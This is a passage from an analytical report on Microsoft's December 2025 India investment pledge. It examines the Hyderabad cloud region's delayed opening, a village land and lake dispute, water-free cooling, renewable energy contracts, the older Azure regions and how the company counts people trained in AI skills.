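In March 2026, opposition members raised concerns in parliament about the exemption. Sitharaman replied that it came with "structural conditionalities", according to MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026). Five months later, parliament removed the two approvals, which had given the government some control over who benefited.

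Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, welcomed that change. It argued that the exemption should provide tax certainty, not become a way to impose conditions on investment or capacity (Prokerala, *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem*, 2026). This is reasonable if the aim is to settle a legal question, but without such conditions, a company can claim the exemption for a data centre it would have built anyway.

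The tax holiday is therefore unlikely to explain the size of Microsoft's $17.5 billion pledge, though it may make serving foreign customers from the company's Indian data centres more attractive. The holiday continues for 17 years after the pledge ends, so any effect on how much Microsoft builds is more likely to appear in the 2030s.

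## The new cloud region in Hyderabad

Microsoft has kept its promise to open a new cloud region in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana. The region, called India South Central, has been open to all customers since 6 August 2026. It is unclear how much the December 2025 pledge contributed to the opening, because Microsoft had been planning the region since 2022.

### The plan of March 2022

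Microsoft announced the Hyderabad region on 7 March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its press release, Microsoft (2022) promised that the region would offer its "entire" portfolio of cloud, data, AI and office products. The release gave no budget or opening date.

K.T. Rama Rao, then Telangana's IT minister, said Microsoft would invest Rs 15,000 crore (about $2 billion) over 15 years, according to The Hindu's *Microsoft India to make Hyderabad its largest datacentre region*. That is about $130 million a year, while the newer $17.5 billion pledge averages $4.4 billion a year for the whole country. The Weekend Leader's *Microsoft to invest Rs 15,000 crore in Hyderabad data centre* (2022) listed three sites outside the city, at Chandanvelly, Ellikatta and Kottur. Three weeks later, Microsoft confirmed in a short notice, *In development* (2022), that the region would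 have availability zones.

Microsoft had already bought three plots of land. It paid around Rs 40 crore for 22 acres in the village of Mekaguda, according to local press reports cited in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and AWS to increase data center presence in Telangana*. It also paid Rs 164 crore for 41 acres in Shadnagar and Rs 72 crore for 52 acres in Chandanvelly, according to *Data centre and dispossession*, an entry in Land Conflict Watch's database of Indian land disputes. The place names differ from the state's list, probably because Mekaguda is near Kottur and Ellikatta is near Shadnagar. Together, the plots cost about Rs 276 crore, less than 2% of the 2022 budget.

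In January 2023 Microsoft raised the number of planned data centres from three to six, to be built in phases over 10 to 15 years. Telangana Today's *Microsoft to expand Data Centres in Hyderabad* (2023) reported that each would serve an average IT load of 100 megawatts. IT load is the power that servers and other computing equipment draw, not counting cooling. The six would have a combined load of 600 megawatts, nearly half of the 1,280 megawatts of cloud data centre capacity that the Indian government counted nationwide in 2026.

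### How the opening date moved

Two Microsoft executives gave target dates for the first phase on the day of the 2022 announcement. Anant Maheshwari, then president of Microsoft India, said the company would complete it in 24 months, according to Telangana Today's *Microsoft to set up its India’s largest datacentre region in Hyderabad* (2022). Rajiv Kumar, who ran Microsoft's development centre in the city, told reporters it would be ready for commissioning by 2025. Both could have been right if builders had finished in early 2024 and engineers had then spent some months installing and testing equipment.

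| When Microsoft gave the date | Target |
|---|---|
| March 2022 (Maheshwari) | first phase complete by March 2024 |
| March 2022 (Kumar) | first phase ready for commissioning by 2025 |
| January 2025 | region open in 2026 |
| December 2025 | region open in mid-2026 |
| Actual opening | 6 August 2026 |

The region opened 29 months after the date Maheshwari gave. Even if Kumar's vaguer "by 2025" meant the end of that year, Microsoft missed it by seven months.

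In spring 2024, Microsoft was still waiting for approval of a main electricity connection at Chandanvelly. In the Central Electricity Authority's *Induced Voltage (IV) calculation in respect of PTCC proposal* (2024), government engineers checked whether a fault on a 1.8-kilometre underground cable could send dangerous voltages into nearby telephone equipment. The cable would connect the local grid to a substation that Microsoft proposed to build. Microsoft said 70% of the building work in Mekaguda was complete by July 2024, according to the technology publication Rest of World.

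Microsoft did not explain the delay when it opened the region. A dispute with residents of Mekaguda may have caused some of the delay, but Land Conflict Watch recorded that the dispute had not stalled the project.

The region became generally available to customers on 6 August 2026, and Microsoft held a formal launch on 21 September. Three days later, Telangana's IT minister, D. Sridhar Babu, inaugurated the Chandanvelly site, as the news agency PTI reported in Rediff's *Microsoft Unveils Fourth Cloud Region In India, Bolstering Telangana's Tech Ambitions* (2026).

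### Whether the region counts towards the $17.5 billion

The Next Web's *Microsoft brings its fourth Indian cloud region online in Hyderabad* (2026) described the region as the first delivery against the $17.5 billion commitment and said it had arrived "on schedule". "On schedule" is fair by the December 2025 schedule, since early August is a reasonable reading of "mid-2026". But the article did not mention the 2022 dates, both of which Microsoft missed.

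The Next Web's first claim depends on what counts as delivery. It is right in the sense that Microsoft promised the Hyderabad region, putting it "at the heart" of the data centre part of its December 2025 announcement, and the region is now open.

Microsoft planned the Hyderabad region before it pledged the $17.5 billion, so the pledge cannot be the reason the region exists. The region opened less than eight months after the pledge, which is too little time to buy land, connect it to a high-voltage grid and build three availability zones. Oladimeji (2025), writing for the data centre website Baxtel on the day of the pledge, noted that Microsoft had already announced the 2026 opening and that its plans dated from 2022.

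Some of the new money may still have gone to Hyderabad, because Microsoft could have bought many of the region's servers after the pledge period began in January 2026. But Microsoft paid for the land and most of the building work in earlier years. Some of that spending came before the $3 billion pledge of January 2025, so it should not count towards the combined $20.5 billion either.

PTI nevertheless described the launch as part of the $20.5 billion commitment, in a report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Microsoft Launches Cloud Region in Hyderabad* (2026). Readers could easily take this to mean that the recent pledges produced the region.

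Microsoft's next data centres in Hyderabad would be a better test of the new money. In October 2025 the company was building three in the area, presumably the ones that have now opened. The 2023 plan included three more. If Microsoft builds those between 2026 and 2029, the $17.5 billion could pay for nearly all of the work, although the plan for them predates the pledge.

### What customers can use there

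Microsoft said it designed the region's three availability zones to follow India's regulations and its requirements for earthquake zones.

Microsoft named four early customers: the Adani Group, HDFC Bank, the lender Bajaj Finance and the payments company PB Pay. Only HDFC Bank described a specific use for the region, which is disaster recovery for its systems in Pune. The bank also expects to use Hyderabad for AI projects. Bajaj Finance said it looked forward to using the region, which suggests that it had not moved much there by August. PB Pay mentioned expanding its use of AI, and the Adani Group mentioned access to reliable infrastructure. These comments come from a press release, so they are weak evidence of how heavily the companies use the region.

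The region's main limit is that it opened with only "eligible" services, although Microsoft had promised its entire portfolio in 2022. Others are to follow over time, but the August announcement does not list the eligible services or give dates for the rest.

This matters because most systems depend on several services at once. Suppose a hospital wants to keep its patient records in a Hyderabad database and use an AI model to summarise them. If the database is available there but the model is not, the hospital must either wait or send the records to another region for processing. Microsoft also warns engineers that some services may not support availability zones even in a region that has them.

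Entrepreneur India's *Microsoft Launches Fourth Datacenter Region in Hyderabad* (2026) gave a longer list. It said customers could already use Azure OpenAI Service (which gives companies access to OpenAI's models), Copilot Studio and several other AI tools. It also named more early customers, including Air India and Apollo Hospitals. None of this is in Microsoft's own announcement, and the article misdates the $17.5 billion pledge to 2026, so its list may be unreliable.

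Microsoft did not say which AI processors it has installed in Hyderabad, or how many. HDFC Bank mentioned "ample capacity" and access to the latest computing hardware, but that does not show whether the region has enough processors to train large AI models or mainly runs models that are already trained.

### How large the region is

Microsoft has compared the region's size to that of two Eden Gardens, the cricket stadium in Kolkata. This gives a rough idea of its area but not its computing power, because buildings of the same size can hold very different amounts of equipment. Data centre companies usually measure capacity in megawatts, but Microsoft's August announcement doesn't include a megawatt figure for Hyderabad.

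The 2023 plan for three data centres of 100 megawatts each gives an upper estimate of 300 megawatts of IT load. State government figures suggest that much less was running at first. In September 2026 Telangana said it had more than 300 megawatts of data centre capacity in operation across all companies, including Amazon, which also has data centres in Hyderabad. Microsoft cannot have been using all 300 megawatts unless the state left the new region out of its count or "more than 300" meant a good deal more.

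Maheshwari said in 2022 that Hyderabad would not be Microsoft's largest Indian region "from day 1" but would grow into that position, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft to set up its largest India data center in Hyderabad*. Gradual growth would be normal, since cloud companies often fill a building with servers over several years as customers arrive.

The electricity connection also leaves room for growth. The cable at Chandanvelly has two circuits at 220 kilovolts, a voltage grid companies use to carry large amounts of power between substations. If one circuit fails, the other can still supply the site.

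Telangana wants 5,000 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2029, more than 15 times what it had in September 2026. The target looks very ambitious compared with a forecast by Puneet Chandok, Microsoft's president for India and South Asia. He said at the formal launch that all of India had about 2,000 megawatts and would reach 6,000 to 7,000 by 2035, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Expands India Footprint With New Hyderabad Cloud Region* (2026).

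### Cooling without water

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a data centre with an IT load of 100 megawatts has to remove about 100 megawatts of heat. Many data centres do this partly by evaporating water, which carries heat away the way sweat cools skin. Microsoft uses air-cooled chillers in Hyderabad instead.

An air-cooled chiller works much like a household air conditioner. Liquid in a closed loop carries heat from the server rooms to the chiller, where a refrigerant absorbs the heat and boils into a gas. A compressor then squeezes the gas until it is hotter than the air outside, and fans blow outside air over the pipes to remove the heat. The refrigerant turns back into a liquid, a valve lowers its pressure and temperature, and the cycle repeats. Engineers fill the closed loop once and top it up if it leaks, so cooling does not use up water every day.

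The amount of water saved can be large. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing 100 megawatts by evaporation alone would take about 3.6 million litres a day. BehanBox's *‘Distributing Land Like Candy’* (2026), an investigation of Indian data centres, puts the water use of a 100-megawatt site at up to two million litres a day, enough for 6,500 households. That is plausible, since few sites rely on evaporation all the time. Rest of World says an "average" data centre uses much more, three to five million gallons (about 11 to 19 million litres) a day. Evaporating that much would cool a site three to five times as large as each of the planned Hyderabad data centres, so the figure is a poor guide to how much water use Microsoft has avoided.

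Air-cooled chillers use more electricity than evaporative cooling. On a dry 40°C afternoon, evaporation can cool water well below the air temperature, while an air-cooled chiller's compressor has to work harder to heat the refrigerant above 40°C before the fans can remove any heat.

Microsoft has not said how much extra electricity this takes in Hyderabad. Suppose an air-cooled chiller removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity, and a water-cooled system removes six. To remove 100 megawatts of heat, the air-cooled chiller would need 25 megawatts of electricity and the water-cooled system about 17. The extra 8 megawatts is about 8% of the electricity that the servers use. The actual extra electricity use would vary with the weather and the equipment, and would be smaller on cool nights.

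Generating that electricity may also take water. Coal plants with cooling towers typically use two to three litres per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 8 extra megawatts from coal could take roughly 400,000 to 600,000 litres a day at the power station. That is far less than two million litres, and the power station may be somewhere with more water to spare.

Microsoft's claim also covers only cooling, not the water used in construction or by people working in the buildings. But for villages where farmers depend on wells and seasonal lakes, the choice of air-cooled chillers removes what would probably have been the largest demand for water. Microsoft (2024) had already said in a fact sheet published 20 months before the $17.5 billion pledge that its Indian facilities used these chillers and no cooling water.

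### What the renewable energy contracts show

Microsoft has signed long-term energy agreements in India tied to more than 1,000 megawatts of projects, of which over 630 megawatts are already operating. These agreements have helped get new solar and wind farms built, but they are not evidence that the Hyderabad data centres run on renewable power.

One reason is that a solar or wind farm rarely produces its full capacity. Solar panels generate nothing at night, and wind turbines slow down in calm weather. If the projects average 25% of their capacity over a year, which is a rough assumption, the 630 megawatts now in operation supply about 160 megawatts, and the full 1,000 would supply 250. Three data centres at 100 megawatts each, plus 25 megawatts each for cooling as in the illustration above, would need 375. The contracts also have to cover Microsoft's other Indian data centres, although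 Hyderabad is probably still using far less than its planned maximum.

The other reason is timing. Microsoft announced in February 2026 that it had matched all of its yearly electricity use worldwide with renewable energy. Under yearly matching, extra solar power at noon in June can offset electricity used at midnight in December, and wind power in one country can offset coal power in another. At night, a data centre in Hyderabad uses whatever the local grid supplies, and coal plants produce most of India's electricity.

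Microsoft's stricter goal for 2030 is to match all of its electricity use with zero-carbon purchases at all times. To meet it, the company would also need zero-carbon power at night, from wind, batteries, hydroelectric dams or nuclear plants. Microsoft did not say in its August announcement how close it is to this goal in India.

Companies can also match their electricity use by buying certificates separately from the electricity. These "unbundled" certificates are cheap, but buying them may not lead anyone to build a new wind farm. According to Baxtel, Microsoft reported in July 2026 that its carbon emissions had risen 25% in a year, largely because it had stopped using unbundled instruments. Its Indian agreements are stronger than such certificates because they support new projects.

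ReNew, one of the Indian energy companies in the agreements, will put about $15 million of its revenue from the contract into a fund for local causes such as women's livelihoods, rural electrification and water quality. Microsoft says it designs the backup generators at its Indian data centres to run on a renewable biofuel.

### The dispute in Mekaguda

The most serious local complaints come from Mekaguda, a dairy village of about 1,000 people. In July 2023 more than 50 residents petitioned Telangana's High Court against Microsoft and 35 other companies and government bodies. They said Microsoft had fenced off about 380 metres of a cart track outside its property, occupied part of Tungakunta Lake and dumped waste there. According to Land Conflict Watch, the petitioners said industrial pollution had affected groundwater in five villages with 20,000 people.

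Microsoft denied all of this in court in September 2023 and asked the judges to dismiss the petition. It argued that it was an IT company that did not dump industrial waste and would not manufacture anything on the site. It also accused the village head, Chinthalapally Pandu Ranga Reddy, of exploiting his position for personal gain, which he denied. The company told Rest of World that it had the necessary permits and had complied with local requirements.

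The state government took Microsoft's side. Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official responsible for IT, said the company had all its legal permissions and that irrigation officers regularly visited the site. He also cited Microsoft's "very high compliance standards" as a global company, but a general reputation does not show what happened at a particular fence or lake. The state also had its own reasons to want the project finished. On 1 July 2024, after Microsoft's representatives reportedly mentioned problems with the village council, the IT minister told a local administrator to resolve them "by evening".

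Rest of World reporters visited twice that month. They saw pipes coming out of Microsoft's boundary wall into piles of mud, and barbed-wire fencing around a cleared area outside the wall. They could not find out what the pipes were for or who had put up the fence, and Microsoft did not answer their questions about either.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lake. In its environmental assessment, Microsoft said there were no significantly large bodies of water within 15 kilometres, only many small seasonal ponds and lakes. Jasveen Jairath, who founded a campaign to protect Hyderabad's lakes, replied that seasonal lakes belong to a connected system and that state law gives them permanent boundaries. If Jairath is right, a company could block a lake by building on ground that is dry for most of the year.

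The pollution claim is harder to assess. The petition covers many companies, and the surrounding area has had chemical and pharmaceutical plants for years, so contaminated groundwater would not by itself show that Microsoft was responsible. The company's defence is also incomplete, because although a finished data centre produces little industrial waste, this one was under construction in 2023 and 2024, and building sites produce mud, rubble and dirty water.

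On 2 May 2024 a judge refused to order Microsoft to stop the alleged activities while the case continued, calling the request "vague". That decision did not settle whether the allegations were true. The case was still pending on 10 September 2025, according to Land Conflict Watch. Arpita Kanjilal, a researcher at the New Delhi nonprofit Digital Empowerment Foundation, later told Scroll that little had changed in the village.

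Residents also disagree with the authorities about land prices. A state agency, the Telangana State Industrial Infrastructure Corporation, assembled the land for Microsoft's sites and transferred it to the company. BehanBox reports that the Communist Party of India (Marxist) alleges farmers in Mekaguda received Rs 770,000 for land worth more than Rs 10 million. The article does not make clear how many acres this covers or whether Microsoft now owns the land. For comparison, Microsoft paid around Rs 18 million an acre in the village.

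BehanBox found that a company buying land a state agency already holds can avoid the social impact study and the consent of affected families that India's 2013 land acquisition law requires in many cases. Mongabay-India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) reports that data centres have no category of their own under India's environmental clearance rules, and that the country has no national data centre policy with common standards. Microsoft could therefore hold every permit it needed, as it says it does, even if no one had studied the combined effect of several large data centres on the area.

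Microsoft has paid for some local projects. Its October fact sheet (Microsoft, 2025) lists a water restoration project in Ellikatta, the renovation of a women's meeting hall in Chandanvelly and support for sports facilities. These may help the villages, but they do not address the complaints in the Mekaguda petition.

### Jobs at the sites

Most of the jobs were in construction. Microsoft expected its new Hyderabad data centres to need more than 5,490 workers at the busiest point and 22.4 million hours of work in total. That is about two years of full-time work for each of those workers.

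Far fewer people work in a finished data centre. Microsoft says each building typically has around 50 employees, working in shifts. Its data centres in Hyderabad and Pune employed 90 people in April 2024, and the company projected 289 employees and contractors across its operating sites in India by the end of 2026. The engineering company AECOM gave a figure of 180 for the Mekaguda site alone in an early plan, but that may include contractors or more than one building.

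In 2022 Microsoft cited a much larger number, an estimate by the research firm IDC that Microsoft's Indian data centre regions had added 1.5 million jobs to the economy over five years, including 169,000 skilled IT jobs. Microsoft sponsored that research, and the estimate covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about work for people who live near a data centre. If a software company in Bengaluru hires more staff because it can rent computing from Azure, that may benefit India, but it does not replace a dairy farmer's income in Mekaguda.

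## The older regions in Pune, Chennai and Mumbai

Microsoft's three older Azure regions in India, Central India (Pune), South India (Chennai) and West India (Mumbai), all opened in September 2015. In December 2025 Microsoft promised to expand its existing regions, but its list included Hyderabad, which had not yet opened, and left out Mumbai. When it opened the Hyderabad region eight months later, it reported no new capacity in the three older ones.

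Microsoft opened the older regions to customers in stages. On the regions' first anniversary, it offered more than 50 Azure services from them and began accepting Indian customers who paid by credit card. It later opened all three to companies from other countries, as it announced in *Global customer access and additional services now available for Azure in India*.

### What customers can run in each region

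The three regions are no longer equals. The differences appear in the list of Azure regions that Microsoft keeps for engineers, here as of June 2026:

| Region | City | Availability zones | Paired region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central India | Pune | yes | South India (Chennai) |
| South India | Chennai | none | Central India (Pune) |
| West India | Mumbai | none | South India (Chennai) |

Pune got its three availability zones in December 2021, six years after the region opened (Microsoft, *India Central Availability Zones now generally available*, 2021). Most Azure regions have three zones from the start (Data Center Dynamics, *Microsoft adds new availability zones to India Central Azure cloud region*). Microsoft promised up to 99.99% uptime with the new zones (Telangana Today, *Microsoft unveils Azure Cloud availability zones in central India*, 2021), which allows about 53 minutes of downtime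 a year.

The Chennai and Mumbai regions have no availability zones, so a bank that uses either one has to keep its second copy in another region. This makes Chennai and Mumbai better suited to backups, or to systems that can stop for a few hours without much harm.

Chennai and Mumbai also lack some Azure products. Microsoft's table of regions for Azure Speech, which converts speech to text and text to speech, includes only Pune among the three. A call centre in Chennai that wants automatic transcripts would have to send its recordings to Pune. The recordings would stay in India, and a delay of milliseconds hardly matters for a transcript, but neither Chennai nor Mumbai could take over if the Pune region failed.

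Microsoft chooses the region pairs, and customers cannot change them. Services that rely on the pairs copy data from Mumbai to Chennai, but Chennai's copies go to Pune, and none of Microsoft's other three Indian regions has Mumbai as its partner. Distance is a likely reason for this one-way pairing, since Mumbai is about 120 kilometres from Pune and one disaster could affect both cities. Microsoft's Arizona region, which has availability zones, is also paired in one direction, so a one-way pairing doesn't mean that Microsoft is neglecting a region.

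### The two sites run with Jio

Microsoft has two more Indian sites, Jio India West and Jio India Central, in partnership with Jio, the telecoms business of the conglomerate Reliance Industries. Netify's *Microsoft Azure*, a map of Microsoft's network, places them in Jamnagar, Gujarat, and Nagpur, Maharashtra. This fits Das's (2025) interview with Microsoft's Puneet Chandok in *Microsoft plans more India data centres, AI talent hiring*, where Chandok mentioned two "Jio-Azure regions" in those states.

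The sites come from a 2019 agreement. Jio would set up data centres with computing, storage and networking equipment, and Microsoft would install Azure in them, according to TeleInfoToday's *Jio and Microsoft announce alliance to accelerate digital transformation in India*. Jio is also a Microsoft reseller and customer. It agreed to move its own software to Azure, except for the programs that run its phone network, according to the press release on PR Newswire.

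For an outside customer, the main difference is the seller. According to Jio's *Azure Compute*, Jio offers Azure computing under its own name from its own data centres. Prices may differ too. In *Azure API doesnt give pricing information for Jio India regions*, an answer on Microsoft's question forum, Govaerdhanan (2025) explained that Microsoft's public price feed leaves out the Jio sites and that customers may have individual agreements.

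Microsoft also separates the sites from its own regions elsewhere. Its regions list omits them, and its page for reporting faults puts them in a separate table, as it does for Azure in China and for the US government. In August 2026 Microsoft called them "datacenters" and did not count them among its four Indian regions. Telecompaper's *Microsoft launches its fourth and largest datacentre region in India* made the same distinction by counting four "self-operated" regions.

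The 2019 agreement suggests that Jio paid for most of the buildings and equipment. If so, the two sites add computing power in India without using much of the $17.5 billion, although Microsoft may pay for software and support staff.

### Whether Mumbai is part of the promise

In December 2025 Microsoft promised to keep expanding its "three existing operational data center regions in Chennai, Hyderabad and Pune". They could not all have been operational, because the same announcement said the Hyderabad region would open in mid-2026.

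Four days earlier, Chandok had told Das that Hyderabad would add to Microsoft's hubs in Mumbai, Pune and Chennai. Microsoft listed the same three cities when it opened the Hyderabad region in August 2026. The three existing regions were therefore Pune, Chennai and Mumbai. The most likely explanation is that someone at Microsoft wrote "Hyderabad" instead of "Mumbai" in the announcement.

A second possible explanation is that the writer started from a list of three cities where Microsoft planned to build and wrongly described them as the three existing regions. Microsoft already had some data centre staff in Hyderabad by April 2024, which would make the mistake easier to make. Microsoft promised to expand Mumbai only under the first explanation.

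Mumbai's status has been unclear before. In 2024, Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft acquires 16 acre plot in Pune India for data center* reported that Microsoft had removed it from its list of regions and might have made it a "reserved access" region. Azure has several of these, including one in Cape Town, for customers with a particular need, usually backup within the same country. Other customers have to apply for access.

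Microsoft's later documents suggest the opposite. *Data residency in Azure* (2025) described Mumbai as open to all customers and partners, but it described Hyderabad in the same words more than a year before that region opened, so it is not a reliable guide to which regions are open. In November 2026, Microsoft's web page of Azure locations still listed West India, but the list was out of date and omitted the new Hyderabad region.

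The regions list is better evidence because Microsoft directs customers to it to find out which regions have restricted access. In June 2026, Mumbai was not marked as restricted, so it was probably open to all customers that year. Data Center Dynamics could still have been right in 2024 if Microsoft later lifted a restriction.

Microsoft's plans for the Mumbai region remain unclear. The city is India's financial centre, so many banks and stockbrokers would benefit from servers nearby. Yet after 11 years the region has no availability zones, and Microsoft has not announced a date for adding them.

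### Land in Pune

The best-documented preparations for expansion are in Pune, where Microsoft bought three plots before either of its recent pledges:

| Date | Place | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pimpri-Chinchwad | 25 acres | Rs 328 crore |
| August 2024 | Hinjewadi | 16.4 acres | Rs 520 crore |
| September 2024 | Hinjewadi | about 16.4 acres | Rs 453 crore |

The details of the last purchase come from BW Businessworld's *Microsoft acquires land in Pune for Rs 453 Cr*. BW Businessworld treated the two Hinjewadi plots as separate purchases, and their prices and stamp duty differ, though the plots are so close in size that they could be mistaken for one deal reported twice.

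Together the plots cost about Rs 1,300 crore, or roughly $155 million. The Hinjewadi land cost around Rs 30 crore an acre, more than ten times the average Microsoft paid for its first three plots around Hyderabad. All three Pune plots would amount to less than 1% of the $17.5 billion, and Microsoft paid for them too early for them to count towards it.

Anything Microsoft builds on the land could count towards the $17.5 billion. It was already developing a data centre on the Pimpri-Chinchwad plot in 2024, according to NE Herald's *Microsoft India buys plot in Pune's Hinjawadi for Rs 520 cr*. It had announced no plans for Hinjewadi by September of that year, according to W.Media's *Microsoft acquires land in Pune* (2024). But Data Center Dynamics expected Microsoft to use the August plot to add to the two data centres it then had in the city.

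The Hyderabad region opened 53 months after Microsoft announced it. At the same pace, a data centre on the Hinjewadi land would open in early 2029, the last year of the pledge. Adding to an existing region may go faster, because the network and the staff are already there.

None of these plots is in Chennai or Mumbai. In its December 2025 commitment, Microsoft mentioned Chennai only once, in a list of cities, and gave no amount of money, capacity or date for it.

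New availability zones would be an easy sign of progress to check. Microsoft added zones to its older region in Osaka, Japan, in April 2025 as part of a two-year investment plan, and announced it publicly. New zones in Chennai would appear in the regions list, but extra servers in an existing building would not, so Microsoft could have expanded all three regions in 2026 without outsiders noticing.

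### The claim to the "largest hyperscale cloud presence"

After opening the Hyderabad region, Microsoft (2026) said it had "the largest hyperscale cloud presence" in India, but did not say how it measured this. The Next Web attributed the claim to Microsoft, while IANS changed its meaning. In *Microsoft launches 4th cloud region in India*, published by Prokerala, IANS wrote that the new region gave Microsoft "its largest" presence in the country. This is a weaker claim, because it compares Microsoft only with its own past.

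At the end of 2025, Amazon had two Indian regions, in Mumbai and Hyderabad, and Google had two, in Mumbai and Delhi. Each region had three availability zones.

| Measure | Microsoft, August 2026 | Amazon, end of 2025 | Google, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Regions with availability zones | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Availability zones | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Microsoft has twice as many cloud regions in India as either competitor. It would still have more without Mumbai, and its lead would be larger if the Jio sites were counted. But all three companies have the same number of availability zones.

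The second row matters most to a bank that wants its main system and its backup each spread over several zones inside India. Google has offered two regions that allow this since 2021, and Amazon has since 2022. Microsoft did not have two until it opened its Hyderabad region.

Counting regions or zones also does not account for their size, and one region can hold many times more servers than another. Power capacity would better measure how much computing a company can do. Microsoft did not give a total for India in megawatts with either version of its claim, so outsiders cannot use capacity to check it, even if competitors publish their own figures.

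The order is different when individual sites are compared by planned capacity. Google's hub in Visakhapatnam is planned to have one gigawatt, according to Das, while Microsoft planned 600 megawatts of IT load around Hyderabad in 2023. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Google's could include cooling. Google also doesn't expect to open its first phase until 2028, so the comparison doesn't show which company is larger now.

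Microsoft may have been counting regions, as it does when it ranks itself worldwide. In 2025 it said it had more than 70 regions, "more than any other cloud provider". But that doesn't fit well with its December 2025 statement that it "will have" the largest presence once the new Hyderabad data centre opened, because it already led by three regions to two.

Microsoft may have meant capacity, and expected Hyderabad to put it ahead. Or it may have left Mumbai out of its count, which would give it two regions before Hyderabad opened, the same number as Amazon and Google, and three afterwards. That count would match the December list of Chennai, Hyderabad and Pune, but not what Chandok had said four days earlier, so this explanation is only a guess.

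## Training 20 million people in AI skills by 2030

Microsoft raised its training target for India from 2 million people in February 2024 to 20 million in December 2025. By November 2025 it had counted 5.6 million people as trained. The company does not explain in its announcements what someone has to do to be counted, and the courses range from one day to a full year.

### From 2 million to 20 million

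Nadella announced the training programme, ADVANTA(I)GE India, in Mumbai on 7 February 2024, with a target of 2 million people by 2025. Microsoft (2024) divided the target among five groups:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Students and job seekers at rural vocational institutions | 500,000 |
| Young women in higher education | 100,000 |
| School students in remote and tribal regions | 400,000 |
| Government officers | 250,000 |
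| People taught by nonprofit organisations | 750,000 |

For the school students, who made up a fifth of the target, Microsoft promised only to "raise awareness" of responsible AI use and AI careers, which most people would not call training. The company planned to reach the 500,000 students and job seekers through 100 institutions, an average of 5,000 people at each, which leaves room for little more than short courses.

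Nadella had earlier made a smaller, stricter pledge to train 100,000 Indian developers to use Azure's AI services, according to Nagpaul (2024), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says ‘AI is really in the air now’*. That programme lasted a month and had two levels, the second of which tested whether participants could solve practical problems.

By January 2025 Microsoft had trained 2.4 million people in under a year, according to Digital Terminal's *Microsoft Commits $3 Billion to Boost Cloud and AI Infrastructure in India*. Women made up 65% of them, and 74% came from "tier II and tier III" cities, which are smaller than India's biggest metropolises.

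Microsoft then set a new target of 10 million people by 2030, which does not include the 2.4 million. *From civil servants to college students, Indians are getting trained* (Chen, 2025), an article for Microsoft, attributed the 2.4 million to a "previous program of the same name", and South Asian Herald described the new goal as 10 million "more" Indians.

In December 2025, Microsoft doubled its target to 20 million people. The 5.6 million people trained since January 2025 probably count toward it, because the company presented the new figure as a doubling of its January commitment. But Microsoft executives Smith and Crampton (2026) wrote in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that the company set the goal "after training 5.6 million people", which could mean another 20 million.

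In January 2025 Microsoft also signed a memorandum with IndiaAI, a government body, to train 500,000 people by 2026, including students, teachers, developers, officials and women entrepreneurs, according to PIB (2025), the government's press office. Microsoft did not report progress on this commitment in its main India announcements of December 2025 and August 2026.

### Microsoft Elevate

Microsoft created Microsoft Elevate, the unit that runs ADVANTA(I)GE India, only in July 2025, so other teams must have started the work behind the 5.6 million figure. Elevate replaced the company's philanthropy department and combines Microsoft's technology support, donations and sales for schools, community colleges and nonprofits. Microsoft said it would donate more than $4 billion in cash and technology worldwide over five years.

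The unit is thus partly a charity and partly a sales organisation. Its AI training can be useful to teachers, but Microsoft also has a commercial reason to offer it, because a teacher who learns to plan lessons with Copilot may later ask her school to buy it.

Elevate's spending is also hard to compare with cash. Smith and Crampton reported that Microsoft put more than $2 billion into school, nonprofit and skills training programmes across the Global South in its 2025 financial year, but they included donated technology and discounts in that sum. If Microsoft values a donated licence at its list price, the licence adds far more to the total than it costs the company to supply. The $17.5 billion pledge also covers skills training, and Microsoft has not said whether it will count donations and discounts there too.

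### What counts as "trained"

One of the shorter courses is a one-day class in AI, office software and cybersecurity for government officers in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. Chen described one participant, Raghavendra Pratap Singh, who learned to use Copilot and ChatGPT there. The trainer, Ateet Dixit, said some officers arrive without knowing what AI is.

Companies can sign up their staff through Microsoft's *ADVANTA(I)GE INDIA* web page for free sessions on AI, Copilot, security and prompt engineering (writing good instructions for an AI model). Microsoft's training partners run the sessions. The page mentions no minimum length or final test. It advertises that Microsoft-certified IT professionals "perform 26% better", but that claim is about people who have earned a certification, so it doesn't show the value of attending a free session.

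TechSaksham, a course for college students that Microsoft runs with the German software company SAP, introduces programming languages such as Python and Java and includes practice job interviews.

Microsoft's worldwide training goal is to help 20 million people earn an AI credential by 2028. For India, it promises to "equip" the same number of people with "essential AI skills" by 2030, without mentioning a credential. The difference in wording suggests that the Indian count uses a looser standard. If all 5.6 million Indians counted by November 2025 had earned a credential, India would have supplied 28% of the worldwide goal.

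Counting enrolments can overstate how many people have been trained, because one person can enrol in several courses and many people who enrol in free courses never finish them. In April 2026, Microsoft promised to train 3 million Australians by the end of 2028 and cited a partnership with "enrolments reaching 500,000" (Microsoft, 2026). The company has not ruled out counting enrolments in India, though the Australian figure does not prove that it does.

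The Indian total may also count some people twice. If a civil servant takes the one-day course with one organisation and a Copilot session with another, each reports one person trained. Unless someone compares the two lists, she appears twice in the total. Microsoft works with ministries, state governments, nonprofits and training companies, so avoiding this would take a shared record, such as a phone number for each participant. The company always describes its total as "people", but has not explained how it removes duplicates.

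Different companies can also count the same person. SAP plans to train 2 million Indians by 2030, according to Rediff's *SAP's Ambitious Plan To Upskill 2 Million Indians In AI By 2030* (2026), and a TechSaksham student could count towards both companies' targets. Each company could defend its own figure, but adding the two together would overstate how many Indians they had trained.

### The one-year micro-degree

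Microsoft's most thorough course is AI Programming Assistant, a one-year "micro-degree" it runs with the skills ministry. Students spend 1,600 hours on Python, databases, data science, generative AI and communication skills, according to Microsoft's *Micro-degree, macro impact*. At least half of each intake must be women.

The course began in August 2024 at about 15 National Skill Training Institutes (government vocational colleges), according to Fiinews' *Technology* (2024). By November 2025 it had spread to 33 institutes and trained just over 350 students, an average of about 11 per institute.

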